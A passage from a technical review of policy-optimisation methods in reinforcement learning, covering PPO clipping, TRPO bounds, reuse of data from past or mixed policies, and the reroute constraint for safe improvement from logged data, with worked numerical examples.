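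*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) somewhat exaggerates the result in the last row by describing PPO without clipping as indistinguishable from the full algorithm. That description is fair for Humanoid, but on Walker2d the 95% confidence intervals, 2,701 to 3,024 without clipping and 3,157 to 3,426 with it, do not overlap.

PPO without clipping scored −0.39 in 2017 but did well in 2020. The 2017 comparison kept the other settings fixed, whereas Engstrom and colleagues retuned them in 2020 and chose learning rates for the unclipped version that were four to eight times lower than for standard PPO. The smaller steps probably did much of what clipping normally does.

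### Recent attempts to control the ratio

The studies from 2018 to 2020 used small networks, and newer results suggest that larger ones make the problem worse. In *Simple Policy Optimization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained PPO on six MuJoCo tasks with policy networks of three and seven layers, and recorded the highest batch average of |r − 1| during training. With three layers, this maximum was between 0.16 and 0.23 on four tasks but reached 2,547 and 3,690 on the other two. With seven layers, it was above 100 on all six tasks, and PPO's return was lower on each than with three layers.

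The expected value of |r − 1| under the old policy is twice the total variation distance between the old and new policies, so it can't exceed 2. Batch averages in the thousands mean that training had made some of the sampled actions far more likely.

Xie and colleagues replace the clipped term with

r × Â − |Â| / (2c) × (r − 1)².

This term peaks at a ratio of 1 + c for a positive advantage and 1 − c for a negative one, and falls on both sides. For the robot's shortcut, it is 1.19 at a ratio of 1.2 and −37.8 at a ratio of 5, so the gradient pulls the policy back. Their method, SPO, kept the average deviation below 0.2 on all six tasks at both depths, and with seven layers it scored higher than PPO on every task. But with three layers, PPO scored higher on three of the four tasks where its ratios had stayed under control. Tighter control can therefore reduce performance somewhat when PPO is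 already stable. Wang and colleagues had proposed a similar remedy in 2019, an objective that slopes downwards outside the trust region instead of becoming flat.

Other researchers measure the distance between policies differently. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* states the trust region as a limit on the maximum total variation. *Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?* (Trivedi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) argues that an average KL limit doesn't prevent rare, very large ratios. For example, an action whose probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 has a ratio of 100, but the KL divergence is only 0.0095. The paper proposes measuring the overlap between the policies instead, defined as the sum over actions of √(old probability × new probability).

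BPPO, one of the algorithms from Trivedi and colleagues, clips the square root of the ratio. On the humanoid, averaged over nine runs, PPO stopped improving early while BPPO continued to learn. PPO's ratios had shrunk during training, and it appeared to stall because its updates had become too small, not too large. Trivedi and colleagues write that BPPO bounds the ratio, but it uses the same minimum as PPO, so its terms also become flat outside the range and it does not strictly limit the ratio either.

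### Why training usually works anyway

Both algorithms have a good practical record. TRPO learned swimming, hopping and walking from scratch in 2015, and Achiam and colleagues wrote two years later that trust region steps "usually give monotonic improvements". But the TRPO paper's learning curves for the robot tasks are averages of five runs, and an average can rise smoothly while individual runs go up and down. On Atari games, Schulman and colleagues ran each version of TRPO only once per game and noted that performance varied substantially between runs.

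Updates can still improve the policy without the proof. The delivery robot could improve with steps hundreds of times larger than the bound can certify. Fresh data also help, because each batch has new sampling errors. If these errors mostly cancel out over hundreds of updates, even a gradient estimate that is only slightly better than random can produce progress. This may be how the agents that Ilyas and colleagues studied kept improving.

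Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning*, offer a more theoretical explanation. They maximise the surrogate while requiring every ratio to stay between 1 − c and 1 + c. In the simplest case, where the probability splits evenly around the median, the best policy multiplies the probability of each better-than-median action by 1 + c and that of every other action by 1 − c. The robot's junction has no such even split, and the best policy there under the same limit takes the shortcut with probability 0.12.

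If the action values are exact, this policy has a non-negative expected advantage in every state, so by the performance difference identity it can't lower the return, whatever the discount factor. PPO's gradient moves each ratio towards nearly the same targets and stops once the ratio reaches its target, so Ao and colleagues interpret PPO as an approximation to this optimal update.

Their theorem applies to the optimal policy itself, which a neural network may be unable to represent. For a network that only approximates it, their bound again contains penalties with (1 − γ)² in the denominator and a maximum over all states. Their algorithm, BPO, pulls ratios back when they pass the target. It scored 3,505 to PPO's 2,498 on Hopper and 1,570 to 781 on Humanoid, but it was slightly behind on Swimmer and about level on three of four Atari games.

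*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview, recommends tracking the approximate KL divergence during PPO training because the policy can change destructively even with clipping. Some implementations stop updating on a batch when the KL exceeds a target value. The robot-training code that Ao and colleagues used adjusts the learning rate to keep the KL near a target value.

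## What changes when the data come from several other policies?

PPO makes a few passes over each batch and then discards it, even when the batch was slow or expensive to collect. Keeping older batches would make better use of the data, but it would mean learning from several earlier versions of the policy. This is the easiest case of learning from several policies. Unlike with a log of behaviour from unknown sources, the policies are known, their action probabilities are on record and new data can still be collected.

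### Reusing data from known past policies

Queeney, Paschalidis and Cassandras (2021), in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization with Sample Reuse*, extended the average-based bound that Achiam and colleagues had derived for fresh data. Their version averages over the last M policies:

J(new) − J(current) ≥ 1/(1−γ) × Avg_i E_i[ Ā(s) − 2γε′/(1−γ) × TV_i(s) ].

E_i is the average over the discounted visits of past policy i, and TV_i(s) is the total variation between the new policy and that past policy in state s. Ā(s) is still the new policy's expected advantage over the current policy, and ε′ is its largest absolute value in any state. To estimate Ā(s) from old actions, the learner needs the recorded probabilities of those actions, which are the denominators of the probability ratios.

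The proof starts from the performance difference identity, which requires the states the new policy visits. Queeney and colleagues replace these with the states one past policy visited and bound the resulting error using the distance between the two policies. This gives a valid lower bound for each past policy, and any weighted average of these bounds is also valid.

However, the penalty depends on the new policy's distance from every policy in the window. On fresh data, the penalty shrinks faster than the gain as the step gets smaller, so a small enough step is certain to help. On old data, ε′ still shrinks in proportion to the step, but the distance to the past policies does not shrink to zero, so the gain and penalty shrink at the same rate and a smaller step may not help. Since Ā(s) can't exceed ε′, the bound can guarantee an improvement only if the average distance is below (1−γ)/(2γ).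 At γ = 0.99, that is about half a percentage point of probability, whereas a single PPO update with the usual clip range can move the policy by about ten percentage points.

Queeney and colleagues built the GePPO algorithm on this bound. It centres the clip range on the current policy's ratio instead of on 1. Suppose the delivery robot took the shortcut when its probability was 0.10, and the current probability is 0.15, so the ratio starts at 1.5. That is outside PPO's normal range, so if the shortcut has a positive advantage, the old trip would contribute nothing to a PPO update. GePPO lets the ratio move between 1.4 and 1.6. The range is narrower than PPO's because the current policy may already be several updates away from the one that collected the data, so each update has to be smaller to keep the same worst-case loss.

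On six simulated robots, GePPO's final scores were 10% to 44% higher than PPO's, averaged over five runs. GePPO also adjusts its learning rate to keep the size of each update near a target, so data reuse may not account for all of the gain.

### Advantages that belong to an older policy

GePPO's bound requires the current policy's advantages in states that older policies visited. GePPO estimates them with V-trace, which reweights old trajectories by probability ratios and caps those ratios to avoid extreme values. In *Transductive Off-policy Proximal Policy Optimization*, Gan, Yan and colleagues (2024) object that the cap changes which policy V-trace evaluates. Suppose an old policy went left 1% of the time and the current one goes left 99% of the time. With ratios capped at 1, V-trace estimates the value of a policy that goes left half the time.

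Their algorithm, ToPPO, uses the old policy's own advantages, which the learner estimated when it collected the data. For a past policy μ, the bound becomes

J(new) − J(current) ≥ G(new) − 2(1+γ)ε/(1−γ)² × max_s TV(μ, current) − 4γε/(1−γ)² × max_s TV(μ, new) × E_μ[TV(μ, new)].

G(new) is the surrogate gain of the new policy over μ, and ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action under μ. The last term is the usual penalty for using the wrong state frequencies. The term before it is an extra penalty, needed because G measures improvement over μ, and the current policy may already be better than μ.

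At γ = 0.99, if the old and current policies differ by one percentage point in a single state, this extra term is 398ε, while G can't exceed 100ε. The term is this large partly because of how the bound is proved. Applying the performance difference identity directly to the old and current policies gives a coefficient of 2ε/(1−γ), which would reduce the term to 2ε. But with either coefficient, the bound is generally below the true return even when the new policy equals the current one, so maximising it no longer guarantees that the return won't fall.

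Gan and colleagues prove that data from an old policy can still be used to certify an improvement if that policy is close enough to the current one, but their theorem gives no usable threshold. Their algorithm, ToPPO, discards data from any past policy whose average total variation from the current policy exceeds a limit that the user has to tune. The bound uses the maximum total variation over states, so filtering by the average only approximates what the bound requires. Removing the filter worsened performance on most of their robot tasks.

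Montenegro, Venturelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization*, derived similar bounds for a window of past policies. These bounds also include a penalty for out-of-date advantages. No update can reduce this penalty, because it depends only on how far apart the policies in the window already are.

They then added old data to PPO while changing as little else as possible. In one variant, each probability ratio divides by the action's probability under the policy that took it. In the other, it divides by the average probability across the window, which prevents very large ratios at the start of an update. If an action's probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.41, its ratio is 41 when divided by the old probability and 1.95 when divided by the average of the two probabilities.

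Ordinary PPO scored an average of 2,530 over ten runs on the Hopper robot. The table gives the scores for windows of two, four and eight batches. In the table's first three rows, the algorithm also makes two, four or eight times as many updates as ordinary PPO.

| Method | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More updates, fresh data only | 2,790 | 1,190 | 415 |
| More updates, old data, own probabilities | 3,240 | 3,220 | 2,130 |
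| More updates, old data, window average | 3,220 | 3,110 | 2,120 |
| Same updates, old data, own probabilities | 2,680 | 2,810 | 2,750 |
| Same updates, old data, window average | 2,740 | 2,920 | 2,910 |

Old data clearly helped, since the same fourfold increase in updates ruined training on fresh data alone. But with a window of eight and eight times the usual number of updates, reuse did worse than ordinary PPO. Montenegro and colleagues suspect a combination of out-of-date advantages, too little fresh data in each update and policies that drift further apart. Among the four tasks they highlight, this happened only on Hopper. On HalfCheetah, the same setting still beat PPO by at least 1,390 points.

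*Generalized Policy Improvement Algorithms with Theoretically Supported Sample Reuse* (2022) develops the same kind of bound further but acknowledges that it supports only data from recent policies. Recent policies are usually similar because each is a small modification of the last, whereas unrelated contributors may act in completely different ways. If an expert and a novice always choose different actions in a state, the total variation distance between their policies in that state is 1, the largest possible value.

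### What has to be estimated when nobody recorded the policies

Without recorded probabilities, the learner has to estimate the denominator of the probability ratio. In a small task, it can do this by counting. *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests dividing the number of times an action appears in a state by the number of visits to that state, and assuming uniformly random actions in states that never appear. The error is at most on the order of the number of states divided by the size of the dataset. This bound is useful in a grid world but not in a video game, which has far more possible screens than any dataset contains. For Atari, Sarafian and colleagues trained a neural network classifier to predict the players' actions from the game state.

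Both approaches recover the pooled frequency of each action, not any contributor's own probability.

The proof behind GePPO also assumes that every past policy gave some probability to each action the new policy might take. Neural network policies normally meet this condition, but human contributors may not. If a contributor never takes some action, reweighting that person's data can't show what would have happened after it. Dividing by the action's frequency in the pooled data avoids this problem as long as at least one contributor took the action.

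Some states may appear in only a few contributors' data. Ten people steered the delivery robot, but only the tenth ever took the shortcut, so every observation of the gate comes from that operator. If that operator always waited there, each shortcut trip has a discounted return of 9. The log contains no evidence of what the other nine would have done at the gate.

The advantage is the hardest quantity to estimate, because it depends on what happens after the action and therefore on who acts next.

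### The average behaviour and the dataset value

Let w_i be contributor i's share of the trajectories, π_i their policy and ρ_i(s) their expected number of discounted visits to state s. The average behaviour is

β(a|s) = Σ_i w_i ρ_i(s) π_i(a|s) / Σ_i w_i ρ_i(s),

so contributors count for more in states that they visit often. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, use the same definition for a replay buffer, a store of data from earlier versions of an agent. With visits discounted in this way, the average behaviour visits each state as often as the contributors do on average, so its expected return is the weighted average of theirs.

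For its action value Q(s, a), the average behaviour also chooses every action after a. Usually no contributor behaved like this, so the dataset contains no direct examples of the resulting returns. The simplest estimate is the average return that contributors obtained after taking a in s. With unlimited data, it converges to the dataset value

Q^D(s, a) = Σ_i P(i|s, a) Q_i(s, a).

P(i|s, a) is the share of those observations that came from contributor i, and Q_i is that contributor's own action value.

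With a single contributor, Q^D and Q are the same. *Q-Transformer* (2023), which trains on good demonstrations mixed with poorer trials, equates observed returns with the action values of the behaviour policy. For mixed data, this is correct only if "the behaviour policy" means picking one contributor at random to act for the whole trajectory. The average behaviour instead amounts to picking again at every step. In the data, an early action is evidence of which contributor will act later, so Q^D includes that contributor's later skill in the early action's value.

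Q^D and Q also agree if contributors whose paths split never reach the same state later. With the robot's shortcut, for example, only the tenth operator ever reaches the gate, so the average behaviour there is that operator's own, and the observed returns give the correct value of that behaviour.

### An expert, a novice and a shared state

The two values differ when contributors with different skills arrive in the same state. Suppose an expert and a novice each supply half the trajectories, and there is no discounting. The expert first takes action a, which gives no immediate reward, while the novice takes action b, which gives a reward of 0.1. Both actions lead to the same second state. From there the expert succeeds, for a total return of 1, and the novice fails, for a total return of 0.1.

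| First action | If the expert continues | If the novice continues | Observed, Q^D | Average behaviour, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| b | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

In the second state, the average behaviour succeeds half the time, whichever action came before. Action b is therefore better by its reward of 0.1. It would also be better for the expert alone and for the novice alone. Yet a is ahead by 0.9 in the observed returns, because the returns after a include the expert's later success.

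Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. *Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational Settings* (2018) explains it with two treatments for kidney stones. One treatment has the higher recovery rate overall, but the other works better both for patients with small stones and for patients with large ones. In the example here, the person acting corresponds to stone size.

The average behaviour has an expected return of 0.55. If an update moves probability p from action b to action a in the first state and changes nothing else, the expected return falls by 0.1p. Always choosing a in that state lowers it to 0.50, although an estimate based on the observed returns would show a gain of 0.45.

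A full update would probably hide this loss. In the second state, the data correctly show that success is worth 1 and failure 0. If the update also switches to success there, the return rises from 0.55 to 1.0, which looks like a large improvement to anyone who checks only the total. But b followed by success would earn 1.1. The surrogate objective counts the expert's success in both states, so it predicts a return of 0.55 + 0.45 + 0.50 = 1.5, which no policy can achieve.

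More data do not correct the mistake. The returns in this example have no randomness, so one trajectory from each person already gives the final estimates, and more trajectories would only make those estimates look more trustworthy. Errors from rarely sampled actions, by contrast, shrink as the dataset grows.

Labels showing who produced each trajectory wouldn't be enough either, because neither person ever tried the other's first action. If each had occasionally done so, we could learn that b is better by comparing a and b separately for each person. But dividing the data leaves less for each estimate. Peng and colleagues faced this trade-off with their replay buffer, where the learner knows which policy produced the data. Their derivation uses an average of the past policies' value functions, but they fit a single mean value function to the pooled data because separate ones could be very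 inaccurate with little data from each policy.

In the example, that mean value is 0.55 in the first state. With observed returns, the method would assign an advantage of 0.45 to action a and −0.45 to action b, and so favour a, the wrong action. The effect should be much weaker in an ordinary replay buffer, where neighbouring policies are more alike than an expert and a novice.

Mixing data from several policies can also cause problems when the policies have similar skill. *Dataset Clustering for Improved Offline Policy Learning* (2024) describes an experiment that merged three datasets of similar skill level, each from a single behaviour. Four types of algorithm tended to learn worse policies from the merged data than from the separate datasets, even though the merged data were larger and more varied.

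### One-step estimates

A learner can avoid crediting action a for the expert's success by using one-step bootstrapping. It uses the reward from one step plus its own estimate of the next state's value under the average behaviour, instead of the whole observed return. In the example, the second state's estimated value is 0.5, so the estimates for a and b are 0.5 and 0.6, which are exactly right.

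This works because the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on which policy chose the action. *Infinite-horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation with Multiple Behavior Policies* (2019) uses the same fact to evaluate a policy from unlabelled data, treating each combination of state, action and next state as a draw from one pooled distribution.

Bootstrapping introduces its own errors. A wrong value in one state spreads to the states that lead to it, and a late reward may affect value estimates only one step further back with each pass over the data. Sarafian and colleagues cite a bound from Kearns and Singh (2000) in which this delay leaves an error of γ^(kt) after t passes with k-step estimates. At γ = 0.99, one-step estimates need 459 passes to reduce it to 1%, while 100-step estimates need five. But longer estimates include more of the contributor's later actions. In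 the example, a two-step estimate is already the full return, so it brings back the whole error.

One-step estimates can also fail if contributors acted on information missing from the log. Suppose the expert succeeds in the second state by watching a signal that nobody recorded. The log records the expert's action, but not that the action works only when the signal is on. A policy that copies the action without seeing the signal will do worse than the estimate based on the log.

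*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) studies the bias that arises when a learner fits a model to data from people who responded to a hidden context, then evaluates a policy that responds to that context differently. A policy that can't observe the context will always respond to it differently. A contributor's identity is a milder kind of hidden context. It affects which actions people choose but not how the environment responds, so one-step estimates can handle it.

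Observed returns are still useful for estimating the best achievable value of an action, as opposed to its value under the average behaviour. *Q-Transformer* tries to estimate this best value by using whichever is larger, the observed return or the bootstrapped estimate. In the example, it would learn that the second state is worth 1 to a policy that succeeds there. Bootstrapping would then raise the value of b to 1.1, above the 1.0 for a, despite the novice's low return.

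### Does the ranking survive in practice?

Sarafian and colleagues trained their Atari value network on observed returns. They acknowledge that it might not converge to the true values of the average behaviour, but report that in practice it gives "a close estimation with a small error". They derived their theory for a single behaviour policy and describe its extension to many players as empirical.

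One of their theorems explains why an error in the values might be harmless. Suppose we list the actions in each state from worst to best by their true advantages. If the ratio of new to old probability never decreases along this list, the new policy is at least as good as the old one. The estimates can therefore be far too high or too low and still lead to an improvement, provided they rank the actions correctly.

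An earlier version of their paper tests this in Taxi, a small grid world in which the agent picks up a passenger and takes them to a destination. It uses rank correlation to compare the order of actions under Q^D with their order under Q. The correlation is 1 when the two orders are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It fell as the discount factor approached 1.

The expert and novice example shows why this happens. With discounting, the observed returns are γ for a and 0.1 for b, while the true values are 0.5γ and 0.1 + 0.5γ. The observed order is correct only if γ is below 0.1. As γ increases, later rewards count for more, and so does the error in attributing them. The Taxi tests are therefore least reassuring at high discount factors, such as the 0.99 used in TRPO's experiments. Even if the overall correlation were high, the rankings could still be reversed in a few important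 states.

Atari may be less vulnerable than the example suggests, because its screens often show traces of earlier play. If the second state displayed the score, it would look different after a and after b. The average behaviour would then be the expert's in one case and the novice's in the other, and Q^D would equal Q. This might help explain the small error Sarafian and colleagues report. Displaying the score would not help the learner find the best policy, though, because the data would contain no example of success after b.

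In the Atari comparison, Sarafian and colleagues used the same estimates of the average behaviour and its values for their own method and the PPO step they tested against it. Wrong credit for early actions could therefore affect both. The methods differ in how far they let those estimates change the policy.

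## Why can a limit on policy change fail to stop a harmful update?

Suppose a log contains 1,000 records of the same decision. In 999 of them, the agent took a common action, which always gives a reward of 0. In the other, it took a rare action and received 1. The rare action actually gives 1 with probability 0.8 and −54 otherwise, so its average reward is −10. The log contains only the more likely result, so a learner that averages rewards will estimate the rare action's value at 1.

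The average behaviour takes the rare action with probability 0.001. Each percentage point that an update adds to this probability lowers expected reward by 0.1, although the estimated effect is a gain of 0.01. The total loss depends on how far the limit on policy change lets the probability rise, and this is central to Sarafian and colleagues' objection to TRPO and PPO.

### The improvement penalty

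The argument starts from the standard error, the typical size of the error in an average. If the log contains N_s visits to state s, the behaviour policy β has taken action a there about N_s × β(a|s) times. The standard error of the action's estimated value is therefore

σ(s, a) / √(N_s β(a|s)),

where σ(s, a) is the standard deviation of the return after that action. In 1,000 visits, an action with probability 0.5 has about 500 trials, and an action with probability 0.001 has one. If their returns vary equally, the second estimate has a standard error 22 times larger. The rare action in the example has a standard deviation of 22, so one trial can easily hide a mean of −10.

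This formula assumes independent returns and a separate average for each action in each state. Sarafian and colleagues note that Kearns and Singh's bound for k-step estimates also contains a term proportional to 1/√(N_s β(a|s)). Training a neural network on data from one state can change its estimates for other states, so its errors need not follow the formula.

An error in a value does no harm unless an update relies on it. Write π for the new policy, Q̂ for the estimated action values and e(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q̂(s, a) for their errors. Suppose that, according to the estimates, π has an expected advantage of at least zero in every state. Sarafian and colleagues prove that

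J(π) − J(β) ≥ −Σ_s ρ_π(s) Σ_a e(s, a) [β(a|s) − π(a|s)].

The improvement penalty is the double sum without its leading minus sign. The paper's proof is a long induction, but the performance difference identity gives the same result in one step. The true gain is the sum of (π − β) × Q over actions, added up over the states that π visits. Replacing Q with Q̂ + e splits this into an apparent gain, which cannot be negative, minus the improvement penalty.

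When three of the five shortcut trips in the robot's log succeed, the shortcut's estimated value is 1.8 too low. Abandoning the shortcut then appears to gain 0.06, but the improvement penalty is 0.18, so the expected return falls by 0.12.

If we treat π as fixed, the term for one action in one state has a variance of

ρ_π(s)² × σ(s, a)² / N_s × (β − π)² / β.

Only the last factor depends directly on how the update changes this action's probability. It is the squared change in probability divided by the old probability β, which equals β × (ratio − 1)². For the same change in probability, an action that is ten times rarer contributes ten times the variance. Sarafian and colleagues conclude that a safe limit has to control this factor.

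### Two different errors

TRPO's trust region addresses another problem, the surrogate objective's reliance on the old policy's state visits. With estimated values, the true gain splits exactly into three parts:

J(π) − J(β) = estimated surrogate gain + Σ_s [ρ_π(s) − ρ_β(s)] Â(s) − improvement penalty.

Â(s) is the new policy's expected advantage in state s according to the estimates. The middle term is the error from the change in how often the policy visits each state, and the last term is the error from wrong value estimates.

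Either error alone can ruin an update. For the robot that changes its behaviour at both the junction and the gate, the values are exact and the three parts are 0.21, −1.08 and 0. The whole loss comes from visiting the gate more often. In the rare-action example, the task ends after one decision, so the update can't change how often states are visited. If the learner switches entirely to the rare action, the estimated gain is 0.999, the improvement penalty is 10.989, and the expected reward falls by 9.99.

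TRPO's theorem does not cover the second loss. The coefficient of its KL penalty is proportional to γ, which can be 0 for a single decision. The penalty then disappears, and the theorem permits a complete switch to the action that looks best, which would be the right choice if the advantages were exact.

In the 2020 version of *Constrained Policy Improvement for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Sarafian, Tamar and Kraus write that earlier constrained methods assume known action values and treat safety as a matter of step size. They also object that double Q-learning and TD3, which correct a tendency to overrate the best-looking actions, leave other errors from incomplete data uncorrected.

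### What the usual limits allow

A total variation limit of δ lets an update raise any action's probability by up to δ, however rare the action was. With a limit of 0.25, an action's probability can rise from 0.001 to 0.251. If the action's original probability was β, the variance factor can reach δ²/β, which grows without bound as β approaches zero.

When a rare action becomes common, TRPO's divergence, D_KL(β‖π), grows almost entirely because other actions lose probability. Sarafian and colleagues illustrate this with two actions, one of which the behaviour policy β never takes. If the new policy π gives that action probability α, the divergence is −ln(1 − α), so a limit of δ allows α to reach 1 − e^(−δ).

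The paper's appendix incorrectly gives the divergence as −log α and concludes that α = e^(−δ). At δ = 0.01, this formula gives α = 0.99, but the correct value is about 0.01. The qualitative point still holds, because an action that starts at zero probability has no finite probability ratio under either formula. But if TRPO's usual limit applied in every state, an action absent from the data could gain only about one percentage point. In the rare-action example, the probability would rise to about 0.0135.

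But TRPO limits only the average divergence over states. If this state makes up 1% of the data and the policy changes nowhere else, an average limit of 0.01 allows a divergence of 1 here, which can raise the rare action's probability to about 0.635. Most of the danger in this example therefore comes from averaging over states, not from using KL divergence.

The opposite direction, D_KL(π‖β), is infinite if the new policy takes an action that β never takes. Sarafian and colleagues call this "forward KL" and write that it bounds the variance factor. That is true if the learner subtracts the divergence, multiplied by a fixed weight λ, from its objective. The best policy is then proportional to β × exp(Q̂/λ), and the ratio π/β cannot exceed exp(R/λ), where R is the range of the estimated values.

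This bound depends heavily on the scale of the rewards, as Sarafian and colleagues acknowledge. In the example, where R is 1, a weight of 1 lets the rare action's probability rise only to 0.0027, but a weight of 0.1 lets it rise to 0.957. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing the weight by ten.

If the limit on D_KL(π‖β) is fixed instead of the weight, the variance factor has no upper bound, because it can grow as the action gets rarer. At a limit of 0.01, an action with probability 0.001 can become about eight times as likely, which gives a variance factor of 0.05. An action with probability one in a million can become about 1,570 times as likely, which gives a factor of 2.5.

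Maximising PPO's objective can even require a large increase in the rare action's probability, for the same reason that the shortcut's ratio left the clip range at the robot's junction. With a clip range of 0.5 to 1.5, the rare action's term becomes flat at a probability of 0.0015. But the common action now has a slightly negative estimated advantage, −0.001, because the rare action has raised the estimated average. Its term keeps rising as its probability falls, until that probability has halved from 0.999 to 0.4995. Any policy that fully maximises the objective therefore takes the rare action with a probability of at least 0.5005. Even with the usual clip range of 0.8 to 1.2, that minimum probability is about 0.2.

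Sarafian and colleagues point out that this maximum is not unique. Every probability from 0.5005 to 1 gives the same value, so the result depends on the starting point and the optimiser. Their procedure for maximising the PPO objective exactly gives all the leftover probability to the action with the highest estimated advantage, which they call "the unsafe approach". In the example, that action's probability would become 1.

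In practice, PPO rarely maximizes its objective fully. In the example, once the rare action's probability passes 0.0015, the slope of the objective drops to a thousandth of its initial value, so a few steps of ordinary gradient ascent might leave the probability far below 0.5. But this protection depends on stopping early, and it could disappear with more passes over the data or in a network where updates to other states also change this probability.

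### The reroute constraint

Sarafian and colleagues propose limiting every action's ratio directly:

c_min × β(a|s) ≤ π(a|s) ≤ c_max × β(a|s).

This is called the reroute constraint, and the method that uses it is Rerouted Behavior Improvement. With limits of 0.5 and 1.5, each action's new probability must stay between half and one and a half times its old one. The variance factor is then at most β/4 for each action, so the sum over a state's actions is at most 0.25. Rare actions contribute the least to this sum, instead of the most.

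Every policy within these limits has a total variation of at most 0.25 from β, but many policies with that total variation break the limits. A total variation limit would have to be 0.0005 to keep the rare action's probability from exceeding 0.0015. That limit would let two equally likely actions shift by only 0.05 percentage points, whereas reroute lets them shift by 25 percentage points.

Finding the best policy within the constraint is a small linear programme in each state. The algorithm, Max-Reroute, works as follows:

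1. Give every action c_min times its old probability, which leaves 1 − c_min to distribute.
2. Take the action with the highest estimated advantage and raise it to c_max times its old probability, or as far as the remaining probability allows.
3. Continue with the next-best action until nothing is left.

In the rare-action example, the two actions start at 0.4995 and 0.0005, with 0.5 of the probability left to distribute. The rare action receives 0.001, which brings it to 0.0015, and the common action receives the remaining 0.499.

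The table compares the results of updates that fully maximise the estimated reward, or PPO's clipped version of it, within the limit.

| Limit on the update | New probability of the rare action | True loss in expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reroute, 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.0015 | 0.005 |
| D_KL(π‖β) at most 0.01 in this state | 0.0082 | 0.07 |
| D_KL(β‖π) at most 0.01 in this state | 0.0135 | 0.125 |
| Total variation at most 0.25 | 0.251 | 2.5 |
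| PPO, clip range 0.5 to 1.5 | at least 0.5005 | at least 5.0 |
| D_KL(β‖π) at most 0.01 on average, with all the change in this state | 0.635 | 6.3 |
| No limit | 1 | 9.99 |

The limits in the table are not equally strict, so the table does not rank the measures in general. Sarafian and colleagues chose 0.25 for total variation because it is just large enough to contain the reroute region, and the KL limit of 0.01 comes from the TRPO paper.

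Max-Reroute uses only the order of the estimated advantages, so by the ranking theorem it improves the policy whenever that order is correct, however much the visited states shift. But choosing the best action probabilities in each state separately does not always maximize the true gain, although Sarafian and colleagues write that it "directly maximizes" it. If the robot waits at the gate only half the time, the shortcut is worth 4.5 and the road 6, so choosing separately at the junction would lead it to take the road. If it took the shortcut and always waited, it would earn 9.

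### Where the argument is weaker than it looks

To support their conclusion, Sarafian and colleagues argue that the variance of the whole improvement penalty is at least the sum of the variances of its terms, because overlapping trajectories make the value errors positively correlated. But each error is multiplied by β − π, which is positive for actions that lose probability and negative for actions that gain it, so two positively correlated errors can cancel when their multipliers have opposite signs.

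Suppose two actions lead to the same next state, and the learner has misjudged only the value of that state. Both action values then contain the same error, so moving probability between the actions causes no improvement penalty. Each term still has a positive variance, so the proposed lower bound fails. The upper bound, which adds up the standard deviations of the terms, holds for a fixed policy. A large variance factor therefore shows only that a serious loss is possible.

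The learner also chooses π after seeing the data, and it favours actions whose values it has overestimated. The improvement penalty therefore tends to be positive on average, which an analysis of its variance alone would not show.

A bandit calculation by Sarafian and colleagues shows the strength of reroute and what it relies on. A bandit is a task with a single decision, here between two actions whose rewards are normally distributed with means of −1 and 1. Let b be the probability that the behaviour policy chooses the better action, and P the probability that this action also looks better in the data. A learner that always chooses the better-looking action is right with probability P, so on average it improves on the behaviour policy only if P is greater than b.

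For example, with nine samples of the better action, one of the worse, and a standard deviation of 3, P is about 0.74 and b is 0.9. On average over datasets, the full switch lowers the expected reward from 0.8 to about 0.47, while Reroute with limits of 0.5 and 1.5 raises it to about 0.85. Reroute moves the same amount of probability whichever action looks better, so it gains on average whenever P is above one half, which is always the case with normally distributed rewards.

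The rare action in the opening example has a skewed reward, and a single trial ranks the two actions correctly only 20% of the time. Reroute loses 0.005 when the ranking is wrong and gains 0.005 when it is correct, for an average loss of 0.003. Reroute makes the loss very small, but the update still makes the policy worse on average.

Reroute also limits systematic errors without removing them. In the example where the expert and the novice share a second state, the wrong first action looks better even with unlimited data. Reroute lets that action's probability rise from 0.5 to 0.75, which lowers the expected return by 0.025 if nothing else changes. A full switch would lower it by 0.05.

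A more basic weakness is that reroute does not account for how many times the agent has tried each action. If a state appears twice in the log, once with each action, both have a probability of 0.5, and reroute allows either to rise to 0.75 based on two trials. If an action appears 1,000 times in a million visits to a state, the estimate of its value may be very accurate, but its probability still cannot rise above 0.0015. This matters for mixed data, where a rare action may be the regular choice of one expert among many weaker players. Methods that count trials, such as safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, treat an action tried once differently from one tried 1,000 times.

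The probability of a whole trajectory can also change a lot even when the policy change in each state is limited. If reaching some state takes ten actions and each becomes 1.5 times as likely, the new policy reaches that state about 58 times as often. If the data contain very few visits to that state, the estimates for all its actions will be poor.

### Chi-squared divergence measures the risk

Summing the variance factor over all actions in a state gives Σ (π − β)²/β, which is the chi-squared divergence. When every ratio is close to 1, the KL divergence in either direction is about half of this, so the choice of measure matters little. But when a rare action becomes common, the KL divergences grow slowly, while chi-squared grows with the ratio itself.

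Chi-squared divergence also supports a better version of the argument. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the improvement penalty in one state, before weighting by visits, is at most

√(chi-squared divergence) × √(Σ_a β(a|s) e(s, a)²).

The first factor shows how much the update can magnify value errors. The second is the typical value error on actions from the data, which training a value function tries to reduce. The bound holds even if the errors are dependent or biased, and even if the learner chose the policy using the same data. For the complete switch to the rare action, the bound is 10.99, which matches the actual improvement penalty to two decimal places.

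In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) prove a closely related result for language models trained on a fixed set of human preferences between pairs of responses. The prompt is the state, the whole response is a single action, and β corresponds to the reference policy, the model that generated the responses. Many methods estimate a reward from the preferences, then maximise that reward minus λ × D_KL(π‖β). Huang and colleagues argue that this penalty is too weak and add a chi-squared penalty to it.

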